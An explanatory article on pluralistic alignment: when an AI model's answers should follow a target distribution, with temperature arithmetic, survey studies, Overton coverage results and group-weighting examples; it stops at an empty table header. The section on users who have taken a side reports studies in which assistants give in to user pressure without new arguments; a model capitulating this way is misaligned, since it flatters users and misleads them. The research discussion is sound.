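# Specifying AI behavior as a target distribution instead of a single correct answer

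## What it means to give a model a target distribution

A large language model often gives different answers when people ask it the same question many times. Its *response distribution* for a prompt is the probability that it gives each possible answer. For arithmetic or a train timetable, any spread in that distribution is a defect, because only one answer is right. Some other tasks need a spread of answers. A researcher who pilots a survey on a model wants its answers to divide roughly as the public's would, and a writer who asks ten times for a story idea gains little from getting the same idea each time. For such tasks, a developer can set a *target distribution*, which specifies the probability with which the model should give each answer.

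Much of the work on target distributions belongs to *pluralistic alignment*. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values, and pluralistic alignment takes into account that these differ between people. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) objected in *Position* that common training methods fit a model to an average preference and so treat human variation as noise. They proposed three definitions of pluralism that later papers still use. Target distributions also apply to tasks that don't involve opinions, such as simulating a fair coin, where the target is half heads and half tails.

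### One question, several specifications

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the example of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In its hypothetical population, 50% of people favor expanding them broadly, 30% favor expanding them with exemptions, and 20% favor keeping current access.

If a developer names "expand broadly", the majority view, as the one correct answer, every other response counts as an error, including the responses that half the population would give. If the developer instead lists all three positions as acceptable, a model can meet the specification by saying "expand broadly" every time. Requiring every position to appear sometimes would rule this out, but only a target distribution specifies how often each one should appear.

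The table shows how four patterns of answers fare. Each pattern lists how many times out of 100 a model answers "expand broadly", "expand with exemptions" and "keep current access".

| Pattern | One correct answer ("expand broadly") | Acceptable set, any member will do | Acceptable set, all members must appear | Target of 50/30/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | meets | meets | fails | fails |
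| 90 / 5 / 5 | fails | meets | meets | fails |
| 34 / 33 / 33 | fails | meets | meets | fails |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | fails | meets | meets | meets |

The last two columns correspond to a distinction that Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, draw between covering the valid outputs and matching a target probability for each of them. Coverage is often enough for story writing or for proposing hypotheses, where the valid outputs may number in the thousands and nobody has a view on their proper ratio. (The mathematical name for the set of answers with a probability above zero is the *support* of the distribution.)

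A single response can almost never violate a target distribution. "Keep current access" is a good answer to the car-free question, provided that the model gives it about one time in five. A tester therefore needs either many responses or direct access to the model's probabilities. Anyone counting responses has to allow for chance, since a model with exactly the right probabilities will often answer "expand broadly" 46 or 54 times in 100. A person who asks only once gets one of the three answers, with no sign that the other two exist.

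Opinion splits of this size are common. GlobalOpinionQA contains questions from two cross-national surveys, with a separate distribution of answers for each question-country pair. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that in 56.8% of these pairs, no more than 60% of respondents chose the most popular answer.

### How a model comes to have a response distribution

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, the model predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, the program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*, then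 adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Picking "all" instead of "the" changes the probabilities of later tokens, so two runs on the same prompt can produce quite different text.

The probabilities come from raw scores, one for each token. A function called softmax turns the scores *u* into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

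The symbol τ is the *temperature*, which the operator sets when running the model. At τ = 1 the formula returns the model's own probabilities. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* works through the four-token example at other settings. At τ = 0.5 the leading token's probability rises from 0.44 to 0.59 and the last one's falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At τ = 0.1 the leading token's probability is 0.95, and at τ = 10 all four are between 0.23 and 0.27. In the limit as τ approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called *greedy decoding* and gives the same text every time.

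Suppose a model answers the car-free question with a single letter, and its probabilities for the three letters are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. At temperature τ = 0.5, it gives the three answers 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5% of the time. At τ = 2, it gives them 41.5%, 32.2% and 26.3% of the time, and under greedy decoding it always gives the first. The same model can meet the target or miss it badly depending on this one setting, so a target distribution means little unless it specifies the sampling settings under which it should hold. Changing the temperature can't fix every miss, because it sharpens or flattens the distribution without reordering it. A model that wrongly ranks "keep current access" first will rank it first at any temperature.

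Developers do not always control the setting anyway. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the company's programming interface rejects any temperature other than the default for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 also generates reasoning text before its reply unless the developer turns this off, which complicates the picture further. If *r* stands for a piece of reasoning, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* becomes a sum over all the reasoning that the model might produce first:

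P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

No single next-token probability equals this sum, so in practice you estimate it by asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers. If the answers are free text, someone must first decide which ones express the same position.

Training shapes all these probabilities, and Jurafsky and Martin describe it in four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a text but has had no special training in following instructions. The next three stages, together called *post-training*, turn the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions with good responses. In preference alignment, it learns to produce responses like those that human or AI judges chose over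 others. In the last stage, it learns to reason in several steps through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the proportions in its training text. If half the writers follow a question with one answer, the best prediction gives that answer a probability of one half. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues point out that the later stages of training don't reward this matching, and post-training tends to narrow the range of a model's answers.

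### Three kinds of pluralism

The three definitions of pluralism depend on a distinction between correct and reasonable answers. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer *correct* if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it. Designers may add their own restrictions, such as safety requirements.

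Unlike the number of car-free streets in the city today, whether the city should have more of them has no correct answer on the hypothetical figures, because no position comes near an overwhelming majority. All three positions are plausibly reasonable. But the definition does not quantify "significant", so whoever sets the threshold decides which positions count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a designer could poll people and set a minimum level of support. A minimum of 15% would keep all three positions, while a minimum of 25% would exclude "keep current access", which one resident in five supports.

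*Overton pluralism* is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Here the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to a question x, and an Overton-pluralistic model presents all of them. Asked about car-free streets, it would explain in one response the case for broad expansion, the case for exemptions and the case for leaving access alone. It would present the same three cases if the population were split 90/5/5 instead of 50/30/20, as long as the designer counted all three as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues therefore worry about false balance, and suggest that the model also report how much support each answer has.

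In *steerable pluralism*, a model receives a perspective along with the question and should answer faithfully from it. The perspective may be a value, a school of thought or a group of people. Wu and Bodhwani's example is an instruction to prioritize access for people with limited mobility. A faithful response might favor exemptions for disabled residents' vehicles, and a tester would check it against the instruction rather than against public opinion. Some perspectives don't determine a single answer. Residents of the city are evenly split, so if the instruction is to answer as one of them, the developer still needs a rule for choosing among their answers.

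*Distributional pluralism* supplies one such rule. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each response as that population is. On car-free streets, it would argue for broad expansion in about half its responses, for exemptions in about three out of ten, and for current access in the remaining fifth. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

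P stands for a probability, and the subscripts M and H stand for the model and for humans. The question is x, and y is one possible answer. The reference context, g, is the group of people whose answers count, such as all adults in the city or only those who own a car. The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x when it is meant to represent the people in g, and the right side is the share of those people who would give that answer. If y is "keep current access" and g is the hypothetical city, the right side is 0.20. The condition must hold for every possible answer, so the model should give a probability near zero to answers that nobody in the population gives.

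The sign ≈ means "approximately equal", and it covers two gaps. The first is the error a developer will tolerate in the model, and setting that tolerance requires a way to measure the distance between two distributions. The second is uncertainty about the target itself, because researchers can't observe P_H directly and have to estimate it from a sample of respondents. Sorensen and colleagues concede that for many open-ended prompts there may be no data on response frequencies at all.

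The formula does not require disagreement. If 97% of the population gives one answer, a model that gives it 97% of the time satisfies the formula. The formula can conflict with the Overton definition. A model that lays out all three positions whenever someone asks about car-free streets cannot match a population in which half the people take one side. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that tied one of the three definitions to an identifiable human population. Counting each combination of definition and population type once per paper, they recorded 18 cases of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and only 4 of Overton pluralism.

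### Variety, coverage and estimates of opinion

People easily mistake variety across repeated answers for a match with a target distribution. A model that splits its responses evenly among the three positions is more varied than the population, so it doesn't match the target. A model that sometimes proposes banning all cars from the city is even more varied, although no one in the hypothetical population wants that.

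Coverage within one answer is also separate from variety across answers. An Overton-pluralistic model might produce the same balanced essay 100 times, word for word, and each reader would still see every reasonable position.

The third candidate is the model's own report of what people think. When asked what percentage of residents hold each view, a model may write "50, 30, 20". These percentages are its *stated distribution*. They are a claim about the world, so they can be judged right or wrong. A model could state them perfectly and still answer "expand broadly" every time someone asks it the underlying question directly.

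In some models, the distribution a model states differs widely from the probabilities it assigns to tokens. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models to simulate a biased coin and gave them the exact bias in the prompt. The models' token probabilities for heads and tails were far from that bias, but their stated percentages were much closer. The same pattern appeared when they steered five models toward particular groups, such as Democrats or the people of one country, and compared the results with real answers to surveys and questions about which books people would read. They measured error by total variation distance, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. GPT-4's average error was 0.229 when it stated a distribution, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 simulated answers, and 0.550 when measured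 by its token probabilities. The error in its token probabilities was larger than the 0.363 that would have resulted from giving every option the same probability.

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found a similar split in three open models newer than GPT-4. They prompted each model to represent a given country's respondents on questions from the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the top answer in the stated distribution differed from the top answer in the token probabilities. The token probabilities were also far too concentrated, while the stated distributions were slightly too flat. On a measure of spread, human answers averaged 0.766, the token probabilities ranged from 0.17 to 0.51, and the stated distributions ranged from 0.83 to 0.87.

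Some models are more accurate when they state a distribution, and others when researchers sample their answers. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests drawn from behavioral science, shows that most general-purpose models do better when stating a distribution, while models built specifically to predict human behavior tend to do better when sampled. One of these specialized models, Centaur-70B, ranked second-best on sampled answers and last on stated ones. Apart from the specialized models, those that simulate a population well generally also describe it well. A single model's error can still be much larger on one measure than on the other, as GPT-4's was, so a developer has to decide which measure the task needs. An analyst who wants to know what residents think about car-free streets needs only an accurate estimate, and can ask for it as a factual question. A target distribution is for cases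 where the model's own answers should divide 50/30/20, and a survey that finds this split among residents is not enough to show that the model's answers should follow it.

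## Deciding whether a task calls for a distribution

Residents who split 50/30/20 over car-free streets may all prefer a model that explains the whole dispute. A resident who applies for an exemption will want the same decision as a neighbor in the same position. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that whether variation in a model's output is good or bad depends on the task's purpose. Variation is usually a fault when the purpose is factual accuracy or safety, but sameness is the fault when the purpose is to give a user fresh ideas or to represent different groups fairly.

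One question can serve several purposes. Dhingra gives the example of a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions and dosage limits should be the same every time, while the suggested treatments should range widely. A good reply includes both, so its parts can need different specifications. Dhingra offers no rule for cases where the purposes conflict.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025) sorts tasks into eight categories by what makes two responses meaningfully different. Two answers to a mathematics problem differ if they use different methods, two stories if they have different plots or settings, and two pieces of advice if they take different views. In the study, 22 annotators compared 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses. Half the annotators used the category's definition of a difference and half used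 their own sense of one, and the majority verdicts of the two groups correlated at 0.90. This result supports the categories, but it doesn't show when variety helps, because the annotators did not judge whether a user would want the responses to differ.

That often depends on who gets to see the variety. A developer can settle most cases with four questions:

1. Would anyone lose anything if the model gave the same good answer every time? If not, specify one correct answer and let only the wording vary.
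2. Who would see the different answers? If each person sees only one, variety across responses does that person no good, and it belongs inside the response. The exception is a person who asked for a random pick.
3. What does it cost if two people in the same position get different answers? If either would have a fair complaint, the answers should agree.
4. Do the proportions matter? If the user only needs variety, require coverage of the acceptable answers. If the ratio matters, and someone can say what it should be, set a target distribution.

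| Task | Value of the spread itself | Who sees it | Cost of inconsistency | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled factual question | None | Nobody; each user sees one answer | Some users get a wrong answer | One correct answer |
| Simulated survey | It is the result | The analyst, who reads every answer | None | Target distribution |
| Random choice | It makes the pick fair | The person asking, one draw at a time | None, if the odds are right | Target distribution, which the request itself sets |
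| Batch of story ideas | It gives the writer a choice | The writer, all at once | None | Coverage |
| One user's contested moral question | It shows that reasonable people disagree | Nobody, if each user gets one view | Identical users get opposite advice | Overton answer |
| Consequential decision about a person | None for that person | At most an auditor | Like cases get unlike treatment | One consistent rule |

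### Where the spread is the product

Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism "crucial" whenever a model stands in for a population. Their examples include trial runs of surveys and agent-based models, in which many simulated people interact. Each simulated resident can be one-sided without harm because the analyst reads all the answers together. But if a thousand simulated residents all favor broad expansion, the analyst can't find out which survey questions confuse the people who oppose it. A stated distribution can't replace individual answers when each answer leads to something else, such as a follow-up question or a reply from another simulated resident.

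A request to roll an imaginary six-sided die needs no reference population, because the request fixes the target at one sixth for each face. The user wants to see only one draw. Matching the target proportions over many rolls is not enough, because a model that repeatedly counts from 1 to 6 would do that and still be predictable. Each face must have a one-sixth chance on every roll, whatever the earlier rolls were. If a prize depends on the outcome, the developer would do better to have the model call an ordinary random-number generator.

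A writer who asks for ten story ideas sees the whole batch, and a repeated idea wastes a place in it, so the target is a batch that covers different ideas. When ten thousand writers ask for one idea each, no single writer can notice that the ideas are similar, but an editor who reads all their submissions will. Variety across responses therefore has value even for people who never used the model. Dhingra cites evidence that separately trained models converge on similar ideas.

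### Where everyone should get the same answer

If a model names Paris as the capital of France in 90% of its responses, one user in ten gets a wrong answer, even if one person in ten would have made the same mistake. When a model doesn't know the answer, it should say that it is uncertain instead of giving different users different guesses.

Ambiguous questions need similar handling. Dhingra points out that "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" has two valid answers, because Joe Biden held office until January 20. The useful response gives both names with their dates. A target distribution based on days in office would not help users, because each response would give only one name, with "Biden" in about 5% of them.

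Decisions about people raise the cost of inconsistency. Suppose that experienced loan officers would split 60/40 in favor of approving a certain application, and a lender sets that split as the target for its model. Two applicants with identical files then get different decisions with probability

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

The rejected applicant can't tell that another draw would have led to approval, and the lender can give no reason except the draw. In medicine, law and finance, Dhingra notes, safety means consistent adherence to professional and legal standards, and several legal frameworks require that auditors be able to trace a decision. Sorensen and colleagues also consider randomness undesirable where a model's behavior needs tight control. The 60/40 split is still useful because it shows that the case is close, which is a good reason for the lender to send it to a second reviewer.

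On the other side, Sorensen and colleagues warn that unfairness grows when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. If ten lenders use the same consistent model, an applicant rejected by one is rejected by all ten. If each lender instead made an independent random draw with a 60% chance of approval, the chance of ten rejections would be about 1 in 10,000. This is a good argument for variety among lenders, but they can get it by using different criteria that each lender applies consistently and can explain. A lottery makes more sense when qualified applicants outnumber places, as at a popular school. The task is then a random choice with known odds, and the school can run the draw in a way that outsiders can check.

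### One draw per user

The same arithmetic applies to advice. Suppose 60% of a population says children should look after their parents in old age and 40% says they should not. A model that matches this target gives two identical users opposing answers 48% of the time. Each user sees only one side, even in the 52% of cases where the two answers agree.

With more than two positions, the probability that two users get different answers is 1 − Σ p², where p is each position's share. For the 50/30/20 split on car-free streets, it is 62%. Asking again reveals the disagreement only slowly. With the 60/40 target, a user who asks three separate times still has a 28% chance of seeing only one side. The chance falls to 9% after five times, but few people ask the same question that often.

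When a population splits 60/40 on a question, a model that draws its answer at random from that split gives people answers they agree with less often than a model that always takes the majority side. A randomly chosen member of the population would agree with the first model 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) and with the second 60% of the time.

One-sided advice can influence people's decisions. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that a chatbot's inconsistent moral advice swayed people, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and that they underestimated its influence on them. In two studies with 1,925 participants in total, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that the chatbot's advice affected decisions about as much as expert advice did. Some decisions were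 harder to sway, particularly those based on negative emotions. Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments, but the findings are mostly about how people respond to advice. Under a 60/40 target, a model giving one-sided advice would push each user one way or the other at random.

Jain and colleagues' remedy for repetitive output can create this problem. A model first classifies the request, then generates several responses that differ in a way that suits the category. For advice, the responses offer different views. Jain and colleagues suggest that the system could then sample one of them, so responses vary more across users but each user still sees only one view.

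The best argument for the draw is its combined effect on all users. A model that argued the majority side to millions of people would push them all in one direction, while a 60/40 draw would push some each way. An Overton answer also avoids pushing everyone in one direction, and it doesn't leave anyone's advice to chance. Meta, for example, says it wants its Llama 4 model to explain both sides of a contentious issue. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that an Overton answer needs enough space. If a user insists on one word, the model can't lay out two positions, though it could reply that people disagree.

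### How much one answer covers

Assistants already lean toward answers that present several views. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared a 7-billion-parameter base model, Llama 2, with Llama 2 Chat, the assistant Meta built from it. They used 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, mostly requests for information or advice from online forums. Each model answered every question five times.

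The assistant's answers were less varied than the base model's by the usual measure, the average word overlap between two answers to the same question, where 1 would mean identical vocabulary. Overlap rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the assistant on the controversial questions, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended ones. But the assistant's answers were also about eleven times as long on the controversial questions and almost four times as long on the open-ended ones. Lake and colleagues therefore asked whether one long answer from the assistant contained the content spread over several of the base model's short ones.

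GPT-4 rated, from 1 to 5, how fully an assistant's answer covered the information in each of five base-model answers. It separately rated how helpful each base-model answer was. Base-model answers that the assistant covered poorly, such as a block of stray computer code, tended to be unhelpful. On the controversial questions, GPT-4 also classified every answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most base-model answers took one side. Most of the assistant's answers presented both, and they were more consistent from one attempt to the next, so post-training had moved the variety from across answers to within individual answers.

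Lake and colleagues also produced much of this behavior without further training, by giving the base model examples of the assistant's answers and a summary of the answer they wanted. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five attempts had an overlap of 0.33 with the assistant's answer, compared with 0.34 between the assistant's own answers. This is a generous test because the summary contained much of the content, but it still suggests that the base model could already write both kinds of answer and that developers can choose between them.

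The evidence is limited because Lake and colleagues tested small models on English questions and relied on GPT-4 for the most important judgments. They looked only for information that the base model had and the assistant lacked, so they would have missed any view absent from both. A "both" answer also isn't always good. One of the yes-or-no questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and presenting two sides of that question would be false balance. Most political questions have more than two positions to cover.

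Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, criticized the yes-or-no format for this reason and built a test, OvertonBench, from people's own views. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, in proportions that matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The test has 60 questions, 15 on politics and 45 on values and everyday life. Each participant took three of them. For each question the participant wrote a short opinion, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' responses represented that opinion, and voted on at least ten opinions from other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A response covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4:

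coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found

A model's score is its average coverage across the questions, adjusted for their difficulty. The eight models averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.350 for Google's Gemma 3-27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the score would be only 0.687. On gun control, the participants fell into six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, and the other seven models covered none.

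Those are poor results for Overton answers, but a draw from a target distribution would score even lower on this measure. A draw contains one viewpoint, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues calculate that covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169. The assistants' answers, though incomplete, represented more than twice as many viewpoints as a faithful draw would.

The comparison changes when viewpoints are weighted by how many people hold them. The models averaged 0.48, while an answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.524. Only DeepSeek V3 exceeded 0.524, scoring 0.530. The other models' answers often left the largest group feeling unrepresented because they were aimed at everyone. Drawing one view in proportion to its support would also average below 0.524, because the draw would sometimes pick a smaller group's view.

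The two scores can differ widely on a single question. On gay conversion therapy, three models covered only 2 of 13 viewpoints, but the groups holding those two made up 82% of participants. About 60 people answered each question, and on one question the algorithm divided them into 19 groups, many of which must have been tiny. Participants also approved of 49% of the statements from outside their own group, so some of the viewpoints were similar. A low unweighted score may therefore partly reflect how finely the algorithm divided people.

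Covering many views is also different from seeming neutral, since a bland centrist answer can seem neutral but represent almost nobody. Across seven models and the 15 political questions, the models with higher coverage tended to be the ones that people in an earlier study had judged less neutral (a correlation of −0.41). With only seven models, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size.

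Newer models gave mixed results for coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict human ratings of three models from the second half of 2025, on the political questions only. For the original eight models, its predicted ranking correlated with the human one at 0.88, although it rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet too highly. Grok-4 scored 0.348 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.327, both above the 0.299 that Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted for o4-mini. But people's own ratings put o4-mini at 0.358, so it is uncertain whether the two newer models cover more. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of all eleven models.

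### When the user has already taken a side

OvertonBench's questions are worded neutrally, but people often state their own opinion when they ask. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this undermines the whole approach of judging pluralism by a set of responses. Training on human preferences teaches assistants to agree with the user, a tendency called *sycophancy*. A user therefore sees only the answers the model gives to someone who has expressed that user's view, never its overall distribution of answers.

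A small calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Let v be the view a user expresses and y the view in the model's answer. Over all users, the probability of answer y is

P(y) = Σ_v P(v) · P(y | v)

Suppose 60% of users express one view, 40% express the other, and the model always agrees with the user. Then P(y | v) is 1 when the model's answer y matches the user's view v and 0 otherwise. The model's answers split 60/40, which matches the population exactly, even though the model never gives any user an opposing argument.

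Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that pluralism depends on how a model handles disagreement in conversation. They want the model to mark a contested view as one among several (scoping), point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with evidence (signalling), and change its position only for a reason (repair). The model should take into account any new fact the user supplies, but if the user only repeats the demand with more annoyance, it should hold its position and explain why.

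The test used 198 scripted conversations on health, money, civic affairs and other subjects. In each, the user made a claim and asked for guidance, then pressed for agreement without offering a new argument. In one script, the user calls mandatory voting authoritarian, asks the model to confirm it, and then tells it to stop presenting both sides. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73.2% of the conversations. Human coders judged 18.4% of its changes in position principled and 49.1% plain capitulation. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the scripts, moved toward the user's view in 81.4%, with 11.2% of its changes judged principled and 62.3% capitulation.

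Vishwarupe and colleagues present this as an illustration, and it should be read as one. They wrote the scripts, both models have successors, and in a third of the scripts the user's claim was broadly correct, so some agreement was appropriate. Their summary score is also inconsistent with their other figures. It multiplies marks for scoping, signalling and repair, each between 0 and 1, so its average can't exceed the share of replies that showed scoping. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that share was 11.6% after the user applied pressure, but the reported average score is 0.21. The rates of agreement don't depend on this formula.

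Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, broke people's free-form answers into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's response covered. Responses covered fewer claims when the prompt revealed what the user believed. So the problem affects Overton answers as well as target distributions, and a developer who specifies an Overton answer should test it on prompts that reveal the user's beliefs.

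Part of the argument can be restated in terms of distributions. If the target applied to P(y | v), the distribution of answers given to users with view v, the model that always agrees with the user would fail to match it. The part about reasons can't be restated this way, because two models could change their positions equally often, one in response to evidence and the other in response to the user's annoyance, and a count of their final answers would not distinguish them. For a user who wants help thinking through a moral question, why a model changes its position matters more than how often it gives each answer.

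Many tasks, however, involve no such user. A simulated survey has no one to persuade or flatter, and an analyst who reads a thousand answers together sees the overall distribution, which Vishwarupe and colleagues consider irrelevant in conversation. They concede that methods that compare sets of responses are still necessary for what those methods measure. If every simulated resident acknowledged the other side and changed position only for good reasons, the survey would misrepresent any city where people don't behave that way.

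Large-scale generation needs the distribution for a similar reason. Dhingra describes how models given a vague request for people or characters tend to produce members of the majority, so minorities can nearly disappear from the output. Each text may be unobjectionable, so the gap is visible only in the collection as a whole. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) takes this approach to open-ended writing, comparing models' outputs with individual people's responses to find events, relationships and ways of expression that models may fail to produce.

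An Overton answer doesn't help with such a collection. If a hospital orders 10,000 invented patient records to train its staff, no single record can contain every age and illness, so the records have to differ from one another. Ages and illnesses also have to appear in realistic proportions for the staff to learn which are common and which are rare. The hospital still has to decide whether the records should resemble its own patients or the country's.

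## Choosing whose answers count and who may choose

A hospital that wants to prepare staff for its own wards should model the invented records on its own patients. For a nationwide nursing course, national figures fit better. In both cases the purpose determines which population the records should reflect, and few people outside have reason to object. A general-purpose assistant has no single purpose to decide whose answers it should reflect. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose distribution a system like ChatGPT should match, and they leave the question open.

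Specifying a target distribution requires deciding which *reference population*, meaning the people whose answers define the target, suits the task, and who has the authority to choose it. Even if a company matched its assistant's answers exactly to an accurate national survey, citizens could still ask who gave it the authority to do so.

### Which people

Wu and Bodhwani sort reference populations into undivided populations, countries or regions, and subgroups that share traits such as age or religion. Of the 18 cases of distributional pluralism in their survey, ten matched countries, five matched subgroups and three matched an undivided population. Countries are probably the most common choice because pollsters already publish results by country, but that doesn't make nationality the right way to choose whose answers count. For a question about car-free streets in one city, a national average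 would mostly count people who will never visit that city.

A developer could instead match its users, since they are the people the model answers. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Few opinion polls reach so many people in so many places, but all the respondents had chosen to use Claude. The survey missed people who can't afford Claude and people who stopped using it because they disliked its answers. Their absence makes users an unstable target. If a model's answers drive away people who disagree, the remaining users agree with it more, and a target based on them moves further in the same direction.

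A developer that samples conversations instead of users gives more weight to people who use the product often. Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Someone who starts fifty conversations in a week is about fifty times as likely to appear in such a sample as someone who starts one. That is fine for studying how people use a product, which was Anthropic's aim, but it would distort an estimate of what users think.

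### How the survey shapes the target

After a developer chooses a population, a pollster needs a list or procedure for drawing respondents from it, called the *sampling frame*. If the population is a city's residents, a frame of registered voters leaves out foreign residents, and a frame of parking-permit holders leaves out most people who don't drive. A report could still describe the results of either survey as "what residents think".

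Question wording can change the result more than the choice of frame. In January 2003, the Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% did. The answer format also matters. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them, and 58% chose the economy when interviewers read out a list, but only 35% named it without one. Strictly speaking, a multiple-choice survey supplies a target only for multiple-choice answers, whereas most people who talk to an assistant write and receive free text.

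Targets also go out of date. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71% did in 2023. A developer who bases a target on a survey therefore needs a rule for updating the target, and has to decide whether a sudden swing in opinion after a news event should count.

### Weights, and how to game them

Suppose three quarters of the city's residents own a car, and owners like the car-free plan less than other residents do. The table gives the percentage of each group that holds each view, then the targets that result from different ways of combining the groups.

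| | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car owners (75% of residents) | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Non-owners (25% of residents) | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| **Target, weighted by group size** | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| **Target, equal weights** | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| **Target, equal weights, non-owners split in two** | 66.7 | 21.7 | 11.7 |

Wu and Bodhwani give the formula behind these targets:

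P_H(y | x) = Σ_g w_g(x) · P_H(y | x, g)

The target share for answer y to question x is a weighted average of the share of each group that gives that answer, where group g has weight w_g and the weights sum to 1. If each weight is the group's share of the population, the result is the population's split. For "expand broadly", that is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.50. The weights can depend on the question because different people may be eligible to answer different questions. For example, a question about permit renewals might go only to permit holders.

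Some designers would rather give every group the same weight, so that large groups don't outweigh small ones. The United Nations General Assembly does this by giving each country one vote. In the city, equal weights raise "expand broadly" from 50% to 60%.

The last row shows the problem with weighting groups equally. Someone argues that cyclists and bus riders are separate groups and splits the non-owners accordingly. Both new groups hold the same views that non-owners held before, but non-owners now have two of the three equal weights, so "expand broadly" rises to 66.7%. Splitting them into ten groups would give them ten elevenths of the total weight. Car owners could respond by splitting themselves into drivers of large and small cars.

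Softer versions have the same weakness. If a group's weight is the square root of its size, a group of 25 people has a weight of 5. If it splits into groups of 16 and 9, their weights are 4 and 3, for a total of 7. Any rule that gives small groups more than their proportional share rewards splitting, and any rule that gives large groups more rewards merging. Only weights proportional to size reward neither.

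A designer who wants some people to count for more can give the extra weight to individuals. For example, each resident who uses a wheelchair might count three times because street access affects them more. Their weight then stays the same however anyone divides them into groups, though someone still has to justify the number three.

The formula also assumes that every person belongs to exactly one group. Car owners and people over 65 overlap, so a 70-year-old car owner would count twice. The usual remedy is to cross the categories, which gives older owners, younger owners, older non-owners and younger non-owners. Each further category multiplies the number of groups, leaving fewer respondents in each.

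That makes the estimates worse. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives some answer, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A poll of 1,000 people who are evenly split has a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Dividing them by two genders, four age bands and five religious groups gives 40 groups averaging 25 people, and the margin for a group that size is almost 20 points. An evenly divided group could easily appear to be 65% in favor. Pollsters can stabilize these estimates with a statistical model that also uses data from similar groups, but the model then shifts the estimate for a small group with unusual views toward theirs. If pollsters keep the groups broad instead, an AI model can match a group's average while misrepresenting the people within it.

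### What the existing datasets offer

Developers who want a ready-made reference population can choose from a few public datasets. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), and Durmus and colleagues released GlobalOpinionQA the same year. Both reuse opinion surveys. PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues (2024), and Community Alignment, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), record how people judged language models' responses.

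| Dataset | What it contains | Whose answers | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
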